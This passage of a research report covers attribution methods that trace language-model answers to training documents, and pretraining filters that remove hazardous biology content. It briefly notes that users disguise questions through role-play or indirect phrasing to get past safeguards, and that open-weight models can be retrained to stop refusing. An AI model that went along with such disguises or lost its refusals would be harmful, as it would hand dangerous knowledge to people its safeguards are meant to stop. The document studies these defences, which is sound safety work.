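Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large model. With 8 billion parameters, *H* would have 64 quintillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building the table by estimating *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*q*) in many small steps, once per question, and then taking its dot product with each document's gradient. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The program also has to calculate a gradient for every candidate document. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for *H* that require less computation.

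Gradient similarity takes the least compute. It leaves out *H* and compares the gradients directly, like the plain dot products in the table. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that compares the gradients' directions and ignores their sizes. A related method adds up dot products from several points during training to account for what the model was learning at each stage. Because gradient similarity ignores the resistance of the other documents, it picks the college page instead of the list in the invented example.

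*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) puts back an estimate of the curvature. It first treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This reduces the model to a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximation of leave-one-out effects. TRAK then shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. A mathematical result from 1984 shows that dot products between the shortened gradients will probably be close to those between the original gradients.

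TRAK next scores each document, using the shortened gradients of the whole training set to build a small substitute for *H*. It also multiplies each score by one minus the probability the model gives to the correct output for that document, so a document the model predicts almost perfectly counts for little. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so TRAK averages its results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Finally, it moves every score toward zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few documents matter for any one answer. If training several models is too expensive, TRAK can instead use copies saved at different stages of one run.

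Chang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed TrackStar to work on the whole of a large corpus with a single trained model. It processes each document's gradient in four steps:

1. It divides every entry by that entry's typical size, which the training program has already estimated, so that a few parameters with huge gradients do not drown out the rest.
2. It shortens the list with random numbers, as TRAK does, to 65,536 entries.
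3. It corrects for curvature using a table of which entries tend to be large together.
4. It rescales the list to a length of 1, because long or repetitive documents often have large gradients and would otherwise come first for almost any question.

TrackStar does the same to the gradient for the answer, and the score is the dot product of the two finished lists. Processing a document does not depend on the particular question, so a program can do it once and save the result. The table in step 3 mixes training documents with questions of the same type, which reduces the credit a document gets for matching the form of the question, such as "is located in the following country", instead of the particular fact.

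Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data, and the saved gradients took up 87 terabytes. Because of the rescaling, TrackStar scores are useful for ranking documents but no longer estimate how much each document affects the model's error.

K-FAC, which researchers first developed to speed up training, stays closest to the original formula. It assumes that parameters in different layers do not interact and that, within each layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the error signals coming back. These assumptions let it replace each layer's curvature table with two smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full table would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two small ones have about 285 million between them. The program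 can invert the small tables and combine the results.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement that re-estimates how strong the curvature is in each direction, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could search only part of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some documents that were more influential than the ones they found.

### The assumptions that neural networks break

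All these methods start from a formula that assumes the parameters have a single best setting, that training reached it, and that the error curves upward in every direction from there. These assumptions hold for some simple statistical models. Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression model that recognized handwritten digits.

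Large neural networks violate all three conditions. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum. The error may also be flat or curve downward in some directions, so *H* may have no inverse or may give meaningless results. The usual fix is to replace *H* with a similar table that never has downward curvature, and to add a small positive number to each entry on its diagonal. Adding this number, which is called damping, ensures that an inverse exists but also changes what the formula estimates.

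Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the gap between the formula's predictions and the results of actual retraining. Most of the gap came from three sources: retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, damping keeps the parameters near their old values, and retraining a network that hadn't finished training partly shows the effect of extra training. For most of the networks they studied, errors from the formula's mathematical approximations were at least ten times smaller.

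They concluded that the formula instead gives a fairly accurate estimate of how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document less well, while changing its parameters and its predictions on everything else as little as possible. The difference matters when an investigator wants to know what the model would have learned without a document. A model that never saw the college page might have picked up the same fact from another page early in training, and the formula doesn't account for this because it starts from the finished model.

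Even an exact leave-one-out effect can be misleading when many documents contain the same fact. If the fact that Carleton College is in the USA appears on a thousand pages, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, while removing all of them might prevent the model from learning it. Adding up the thousand individual effects will not necessarily give the effect of removing the whole group, because removing the last remaining page matters much more than removing the first. Leave-one-out effects are therefore least informative for the most widely published facts. Training models without whole groups of documents avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

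### Supporting and influential documents

A supporting document states or implies the answer, whether or not the model learned it there. An influential document is one whose removal from training would make the model less likely to give the answer. The college page is supporting and, in the invented calculation, also influential. The list is the most influential of the three documents, but it is not supporting because it doesn't mention Carleton. It may help by teaching the model that places called "College" are usually in the USA.

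In real searches, the top result can be a document that doesn't state the answer. When Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace the answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top result was a page about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. The page has the same form as the answer but doesn't mention Disneyland. For the answer that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top result was a family history that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. It doesn't mention his language, though his birthplace makes Dutch a reasonable guess.

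Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact, 66% named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. Some of these results may reflect errors in the methods. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, warn that influence calculated from a single example can favor text with similar grammar over text with similar meaning. But a model can learn from documents that do not contain the answer. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one extra training step on a passage picked by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer more, on average, than a step on a sentence that stated the fact.

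A document that supports an answer may also have no influence on it. It may be one of a thousand copies, or the model may have learned the fact before reaching it. A document that is on the web but not in the training corpus cannot have influenced the model.

The first premise of the public-availability claim is that everything in the answer is in documents outside the model. This premise is about supporting documents, so a public page that contains the answer satisfies it even if the model never saw that page. The Gerlaw City page would not satisfy it, however influential it was, because a reader could not learn from it who Disneyland is named after. Influence matters for the separate question of whether the model learned the answer from a public page or from private material, or put it together from documents that each held only part of it.

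## How often tracing finds the real source

To measure how often tracing works, researchers need answers whose sources they already know. Some start from simple facts and a collection of sentences that state them. Others remove documents from the training data and retrain the model to see which questions it can no longer answer, or invent facts and train a model on them, so it could not have learned them elsewhere. Ordinary text search is generally fairly good at finding a document that states a simple fact, but influence methods are much less reliable at finding the documents the model learned it from.

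### Supporting passages and influential ones

Chang and colleagues ran an early large test in 2024, when they searched the whole 160-billion-token corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of their 5,415 facts. They used three measures:

- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first supporting passage in the results. A search that puts one first scores 1, and a search that puts one fourth scores 0.25. The researchers average this over all the facts.
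- Recall in the top ten is the share of facts for which at least one of the first ten results is a supporting passage.
- The tail-patch test measures influence. Researchers give the finished model one more training step on a single passage and record how much more probable the right answer becomes. They average this over the ten passages that a method ranks highest.

The tail-patch test is a substitute for retraining the model without the passage, and it takes less compute. It measures the effect of training the model on the passage once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving the passage out entirely.

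| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in the top ten | Tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model.

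Some of the facts may not have been in the corpus, so the recall figures don't show exactly how many sources each method missed. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, which included an average of 2.5 known supporting sentences for each fact. BM25 ranked at least one of these sentences in its top ten for 77.3% of the facts, Gecko for 79.4% and TrackStar for 49.6%. Even the two better methods therefore missed about a fifth of the facts, although the facts were simple.

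Tracing gets much harder as the collection grows. Earlier tests of TRAK mixed the right sentences with only 300 wrong ones for each fact. When Chang and colleagues repeated that test, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when TRAK had to search all 19.6 million sentences. A method that works in a small demonstration may be useless on a real pretraining corpus, which can contain billions of documents.

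TrackStar's reciprocal rank rose as the models got larger and trained on more text, so the passages it picked as influential more often stated the fact. Chang and colleagues think more capable models may rely more on such passages. But the gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

### Removing the documents and retraining

A sentence can state a fact without being where the model learned it, so checking whether tracing finds known supporting sentences is an imperfect test. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a stricter one. They trained one model on the full dataset and another without the sentences expected to teach it certain facts, then checked whether influence methods could identify the removed sentences.

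Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested it on facts that each connect two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They considered only the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. To count as having learned a fact, the model had to choose the right answer from a list, about 32 options long on average, with each of three different wordings. It learned 20.5% of the facts, or about 660.

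For the second model, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both names in a learned fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was so common that this would have removed much of the corpus. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points.

That small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The second model lost 261 of the facts that the first had learned, still knew about 400 of them, and got about 160 right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to weaker competition among the answers. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model could correctly name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

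Some of the 400 surviving facts probably came from sentences that the filter missed, since names take many forms. The model may also have guessed some from general patterns, such as which surnames are common in which country. Either way, removing a fact's obvious sources often did not stop the model from giving the right answer.

The researchers then tested the influence methods on the lost facts, where removing the sentences had clearly made a difference. For each fact, they mixed the removed sentences with 5 million others and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. The best score was 26% on Wikipedia and 35% on a second corpus of public-domain and openly licensed texts, though the second test covered only 52 facts. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and plain gradient similarity did worst.

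The strict scoring counted a sentence with only one of the names as a miss, even if the researchers had removed it from the second model's training data. But some misses were noise. In the Wikipedia results for K-FAC, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the rescaling that stops long documents from dominating the results, since it gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

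Influence methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the same construction, though for reflexive words such as "himself" the best figure was 30%. Facts therefore seem to be among the harder things to trace this way. But the models were small and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once, so the percentages could be quite different for a commercial model.

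Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, had already found that facts can survive this kind of removal. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published saved copies from different stages of training, along with the data in its original order. This let them find facts that a model had just learned, go back to a slightly earlier copy, replace some of the documents it was about to see, and repeat that stretch of training.

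They first replaced the documents that contained both names in a fact, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data in that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, learning stopped completely, but this affected 17% to 44% of the documents, so it gives little evidence about which ones mattered. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

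The models could also have learned part of each fact from earlier parts of training, which the researchers had not changed. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that a model may connect several documents, none of which contains the whole fact.

They then tried exam-style questions, which often have no pair of names to search for. For each question, they used BM25 to pick 1,000 documents and replaced them. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8% on a broad set of exam questions it had just learned to answer. When they chose the documents by embedding search instead, accuracy fell to 57.1%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 26.9%. These results qualify Chang and colleagues' finding that the passages from keyword search have little influence, since a thousand such passages together can matter a lot even if each may do little on its own.

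*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem with another language. Researchers trained a model further on Persian text after removing the sentences that contained both names in a fact. The model still gave many of the right answers in Persian. It may have carried some of them over from English, and a keyword search for the Persian words would not find an English source.

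*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer much cleaner evidence that models get their facts from documents that contain the relevant names. The researchers replaced most of the names in a training corpus with labels such as PERSON184 and trained models on the result. On one set of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy without any reference text fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. When given a text containing the answer, models trained this way did better than ordinary ones.

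But Cohen and colleagues also describe replacing the names in the questions with placeholders such as PERSON1. A model is unlikely to know where PERSON1 was born without being told who PERSON1 is, so the low score was almost inevitable. The experiment better supports the claim that a model can learn to read and reason without memorizing many facts about named things than any claim about which documents teach those facts.

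### Why repeated facts hide their sources

A fact that appears on thousands of pages is usually easy to trace with text search, but the repetition can make it harder to trace with influence methods.

In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned (further trained) a finished 4-billion-parameter model on facts they had made up. In one task, the model learned that an invented function always gives the same output. In the other, it learned arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. They varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact, from 1 to 50, and in some runs they added distractors, which looked like the test questions but were about something else.

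Each method's score was the share of a fact's true sources that it ranked highest. If a fact had 50 sources, for example, the score was the share of them among the 50 highest-ranked documents. TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%, and the other influence methods did badly throughout. Distractors lowered EK-FAC's score further and brought TRAK's to almost zero. For the sorting rules, no influence method scored above 32%. BM25 did well on both tasks because each fact had its own unusual words.

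Yu and colleagues found that much of the problem comes from how these methods score a whole document. Usually only a few of its words state the fact, but the standard calculation averages over every word, so the other words obscure the useful signal.

The usual measure of error, −ln *p* for a word to which the model gives probability *p*, makes this worse. Yu and colleagues compared it with another measure, the negative log-odds, which is −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The gradients of the two are related by a simple formula:

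gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

When the model gives a word a probability *p* close to 1, 1 − *p* is close to zero and the word contributes almost nothing to the calculation. Suppose a document says "Stalled vehicles go to the Birch queue", and the trained model gives "Birch" a probability of 0.99. The usual gradient for "Birch" is then only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For a word elsewhere in the document with a probability of 0.2, it is four fifths. "Birch" is the word the model needs to learn the rule, but it counts for very little because the model already predicts it so well. This probably explains part of the effect of repetition, since a model trained on 50 documents containing a fact will tend to give that fact a very high probability.

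The researchers switched to the log-odds measure and scored each document by only its ten most influential words. For gradient similarity on the function task with distractors, either change alone raised the share of sources found from 1% to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the tasks, the average gain ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

They also tested the new error measure on an existing set of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. When they ranked the documents with TRAK, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% before the change. With EK-FAC and both changes, it fell by 46% instead of 30%. These are large improvements, but Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and one-token answers, so nobody yet knows how much the changes would help with a full pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues had tried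 other error measures with TrackStar and found that the usual one worked best, although they didn't use the exact combination Yu and colleagues recommend.

Chang and colleagues' results fit the idea that repetition makes sources harder to find. Among facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with at least 10,000 such passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned very common facts early, so passages about them produced only small gradients by the end of training. But some of the very common items were also badly formed questions, such as which country "City" is in.

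In the *LMEnt* (2025) experiments, models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. The number of pages that contain a fact is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model learned it from them.

### Disguised questions

The tests so far used plain questions. People who want hazardous information from a model often disguise their questions to get past its safeguards, and this can make the answer harder to trace.

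In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) of Microsoft trained nine open-weight models further on 3,537 encyclopedia articles that other language models had written about people, places and things that don't exist. They then asked the models short questions about each article and tried to find the article behind each answer. To stop a search from succeeding just by finding the right topic, they added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer.

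They compared eleven ordinary text searches with a program they had trained on known pairs of answers and articles. The table gives the percentage of answers for which the top ten results included the right article or a rewritten version with the same facts.

| How the question was asked | Best text search | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
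| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly, sometimes in several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |

The indirect questions were by far the hardest. Even the trained program failed to find the source more than four times out of five.

Knowing the question also helps. For one 8-billion-parameter model, an embedding search found the source of 33.3% of the answers to plain questions when it used both question and answer, but only 4.3% when it used the answer alone. An investigator who has a copied answer without the conversation around it may therefore struggle to find its source.

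The comparison has two weaknesses. The eleven searches did not include BM25, which did well in several of the other studies. The trained program also needs thousands of answers with known sources to learn from. Li and colleagues could make these because they had written the articles, but nobody has such answers for a commercial model's pretraining corpus.

### What a match or a miss proves

These error rates matter because a failed search can be mistaken for evidence that an answer is new. Suppose investigators trace 1,000 answers about household repairs, each containing a single fact, and a supporting document exists for 900 of them. If the search finds 80% of those documents, roughly the rate for text search in Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia test, it succeeds for 720 answers and fails for 280. Of those 280 failures, 180, or nearly two-thirds, have a source that the search missed.

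Longer answers are even harder to trace, because premise 1 of the public-availability claim covers the whole answer, so a search has to find support for every part. If an answer about restoring a harmonium contains ten facts, and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will find all ten only about 11% of the time. Many complex answers would therefore look partly new even if every fact in them were public.

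An answer may also have no source because it is wrong. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of their 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and found supporting passages for 28.5%. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor instead of a comedian. Most of the results for the wrong answers only partly matched the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. Evaluators therefore need to check that an untraceable answer is true before treating it as new knowledge.

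Tracing can also turn up documents that match the topic but don't contain the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read the documents their searches ranked highest. Only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method, though many more were on the right topic. Automated readers also make mistakes. Chang and colleagues checked 100 passages that their program had marked as supporting a fact and found that 13 did not strictly support it. An investigator who relied on such a program could conclude that an answer was public when the pages did not quite state it.

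Even a perfect supporting document doesn't show that the model learned from it. Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is "not a definitive causal claim" about training. This doesn't affect premise 1, but it matters if the developer wants to know whether removing the document would remove the knowledge. The retraining experiments suggest that it often would not.

The most serious mistake would be to treat low influence scores as a sign that information is rare. When thousands of pages contain the same fact, each one can score close to zero, so an influence search could find no source for an answer that almost anyone could look up. Text search does not have this problem, which is another reason to prefer it for testing whether information is public.

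### Hazardous answers

None of these studies traced a hazardous answer back to pretraining documents. The closest is by Kowal and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were ordinary and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They used influence methods to rank the examples, removed those that scored highest, and retrained the models, which then behaved less badly. This shows that tracing can help find the cause of a harmful tendency that researchers planted in a small dataset, but not whether it could find the source of a particular dangerous fact among billions of pages.

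The success rates for facts about capitals and colleges may not apply to hazardous answers. Technical subjects have unusual vocabulary, which should help keyword search, as it did with Yu and colleagues' invented functions. But a hazardous answer may run to several paragraphs and combine many facts, and the user may have disguised the question. Safety filtering may also have removed a public source from the corpus. A developer that had traced such answers might also have good reason not to publish the results, which would amount to a list of the most useful hazardous documents.

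## Training a model without the hazardous documents

Nobody has published a trace of a hazardous answer to its pretraining documents, but researchers have removed documents on a hazard-related subject from a corpus, trained new models on the rest, and tested what those models knew. Retraining shows directly what happens without those documents, which a trace from a finished model can only estimate.

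In the Wikipedia retraining experiments, models retained many ordinary facts after this kind of removal. But when knowledge disappears, that is strong evidence that the model depended on the removed documents.

The main obstacle is the cost of training. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much computation. Every new set of documents also requires a new training run. According to Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, such experiments are rare in public research because they take so much time and money. She said that large AI companies could afford them but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

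### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, while other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion. The researchers came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and they published the work at ICLR 2026.

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million documents in a public collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion came from more web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and examples of questions and instructions. One training run took about five days on 128 specialized chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

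The researchers looked for documents to remove in two stages:

1. A program checked every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had drawn up from papers that experts had selected. The program flagged documents that contained at least two of the terms.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, judged which of the flagged documents were really about the subject.

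The stronger filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the program flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the last. The weaker filter did the same in the first part but used both stages in the last, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even with both stages throughout.

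O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its four-option questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a version with the options hidden, in which they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

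The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general average covers MMLU (an exam on many school and university subjects) and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy benchmark, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 25 |
| Proxy benchmark, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 25 |
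| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 | – |

With the options hidden, both filters lowered the score to about the level of guessing, and general ability hardly changed. Two other combinations of the stages scored 25.2% and 25.7% on this version, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

When shown the answer options, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. They may have kept some of the knowledge, but test-taking tricks probably explain part of that margin, since the model with the stronger filter got 49% of the 405 easily guessed questions right. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not seem to explain why the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. Extra practice on such questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter by about 2 points each, which left a gap of almost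 10 points between them.

Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still understand and use those facts when someone supplied them. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked their own models these questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

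### What the result means for premise 1

The filtered and unfiltered models differed mainly in the documents they trained on. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing, so the unfiltered model's knowledge of these questions must have come largely from the removed documents. Most of those documents were probably public, because the corpus was largely public. The experiment therefore supports premise 1 of the public-availability claim for the tested knowledge, that everything in the answer is in documents outside the model.

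This is partly to be expected, because the benchmark's developers wrote some of the questions from published papers, so public supporting documents existed for those questions from the start. The experiment adds evidence that the model needed documents on the subject. The filtered models had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, including plenty of science, and did not work out the answers from it.

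O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because this knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. In other experiments, filtering has not reliably stopped models from using toxic language or being willing to help with harmful requests. A model can learn these behaviors without learning any particular fact.

However, the experiment gives little evidence about whether an answer came from a single source, such as one paper, because the filters removed documents on the whole subject. In the first part of training alone, they removed about 35 million documents. On a set of labeled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The unfiltered model may also have put some answers together from pieces in several of the removed documents.

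A model can choose the right answer out of four on the benchmark without being able to plan a project or help someone who is stuck, so these scores don't show whether everything in a long practical answer is public. The benchmark is also a flawed test of knowledge, because filtered models often scored higher after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on deliberately false documents. The researchers suspect that these documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

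The unfiltered model also didn't know much. With the answer options hidden, it scored only 11 points above guessing, because the researchers stopped training their models once they reached about 50% on the full benchmark. A leading commercial model knows far more and may have learned it from a wider range of documents, so the same filter might leave more of its knowledge intact.

### Developers' own filters

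Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a chosen score, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from the same family of proxy benchmarks from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests.

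To allow for guessing, they calculated how much of the score above 25% had disappeared:

share removed = (accuracy without filter − accuracy with filter) / (accuracy without filter − 25%)

Filtering lowered the above-chance score of Anthropic's models by 2.9/8.7, or 33%. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score in that study by 42% when the answer options were shown and by slightly more than 100% when they were hidden. Anthropic used multiple-choice questions, so 42% is probably the fairer comparison. Two-thirds of the above-chance score remained after Anthropic's filtering, perhaps because the filter missed some documents or because the model could work out or guess some answers.

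Choosing which documents to remove was difficult. One of Anthropic's classifiers was the best at recognizing harmful text that another AI model had written for the test. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than a model trained with no filtering. They think the real documents may have been too different from the artificial ones. They also suggest using influence functions to find and filter out the documents that contribute most to harmful abilities.

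OpenAI had less success with filtering. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the company reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, on the pretraining data for the two open-weight gpt-oss models it released in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They expected the larger gpt-oss model to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full datasets. The two models did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

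This is weak evidence against the dependence that O'Brien and colleagues found. Halving a dataset may leave many documents that contain the same facts. Also, gpt-oss and o4-mini were different models, whereas the other two teams compared models that differed mainly in their data. But it suggests that a developer can't assume a filter has worked without testing the finished model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed these and other results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and concluded that filtering whole areas of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while filtering narrower scientific topics does not. They also complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another failed. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological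 sequences instead of text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). However, the researchers who built BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models, found that filtering gave only limited protection.

### Filtering in larger models

The effect of filtering may grow with the size of the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents.

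They measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model with medical words removed, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. With whole documents removed, it was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

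The two methods probably differ so much partly because models learn about medicine from documents that are mainly about other things. Rathi and Radford mention an earlier example in which GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up some basic French from English training documents that occasionally contained a few words of French. Removing documents in French would not have prevented this, and someone looking for the source of the model's French could easily have overlooked the English pages.

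Less encouragingly, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that models with up to about a billion parameters could regain filtered medical knowledge with little further training.

All these models are small by commercial standards. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. If a model can learn a fact from one or two pages, a filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents may leave enough for the model to learn it. The measured trend is promising for filtering, but it doesn't show that a leading model's knowledge depends on a set of documents that anyone could find and remove.

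### Why filter documents that are already public?

Filtering hazardous documents out of training seems to conflict with the claim that a model's dangerous knowledge is already public. If a model adds nothing to what people can already find online, leaving web pages out of its training data should not make anyone safer.

Developers can choose to filter out documents even if they believe the documents are public. Chen and colleagues write that models trained on so much of the internet could give dangerous information to people with only basic technical backgrounds, and that this information is hard to remove once a model has learned it. This concern makes sense if a model makes the information easier to find or use than the original documents do. Developers can therefore accept premise 1 and still reject premise 2, that the person of concern could find and understand the documents, and premise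 3, that this person could put them together as well as the model does.

Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to leave hazardous documents out of training. They cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, an online discussion of the results, O'Brien argues that even a model that no longer refuses anything is unlikely to help with a subject it never learned.

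Critics reply that public availability undermines the filter, because a model with a search tool can fetch the documents from the web, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that it could then use them. O'Brien and colleagues accept this limitation but add that a model would probably offer little extra help in such cases, because people could use the search tool themselves. That response relies on premise 3, since it assumes that people could do nearly as much with the search results as the model could.

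In the same online discussion, a reader suggested that a capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science and from traces of it in news articles and fiction. Preventing this might require removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that the model would no longer be useful. The *Deep Ignorance* models did not rebuild the answers on the proxy benchmark, but they were much weaker than today's leading models.

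Filtering can also make a model less useful for legitimate work. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could reduce this loss by giving trusted users a version that can look up the removed material in a restricted database. This would rely on a filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt. That ability is a weakness in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control which documents people give it.

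## Answers assembled from scattered sources

*Deep Ignorance* removed documents on a whole subject at once, so it could not show whether the unfiltered model had learned each answer from one page or combined several. Synthesis means producing an answer from several sources, none of which contains it whole. When a model synthesizes an answer, its developer may be able to show that every part was public, but it is less clear that this makes the whole answer public. People were arguing about this question long before chatbots.

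### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply and cut off blood flow. In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, pointed out that some medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. For example, a fatty acid in fish oil can make blood less viscous, and doctors had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Together the papers implied that fish oil might help these patients, but nobody had published that idea.

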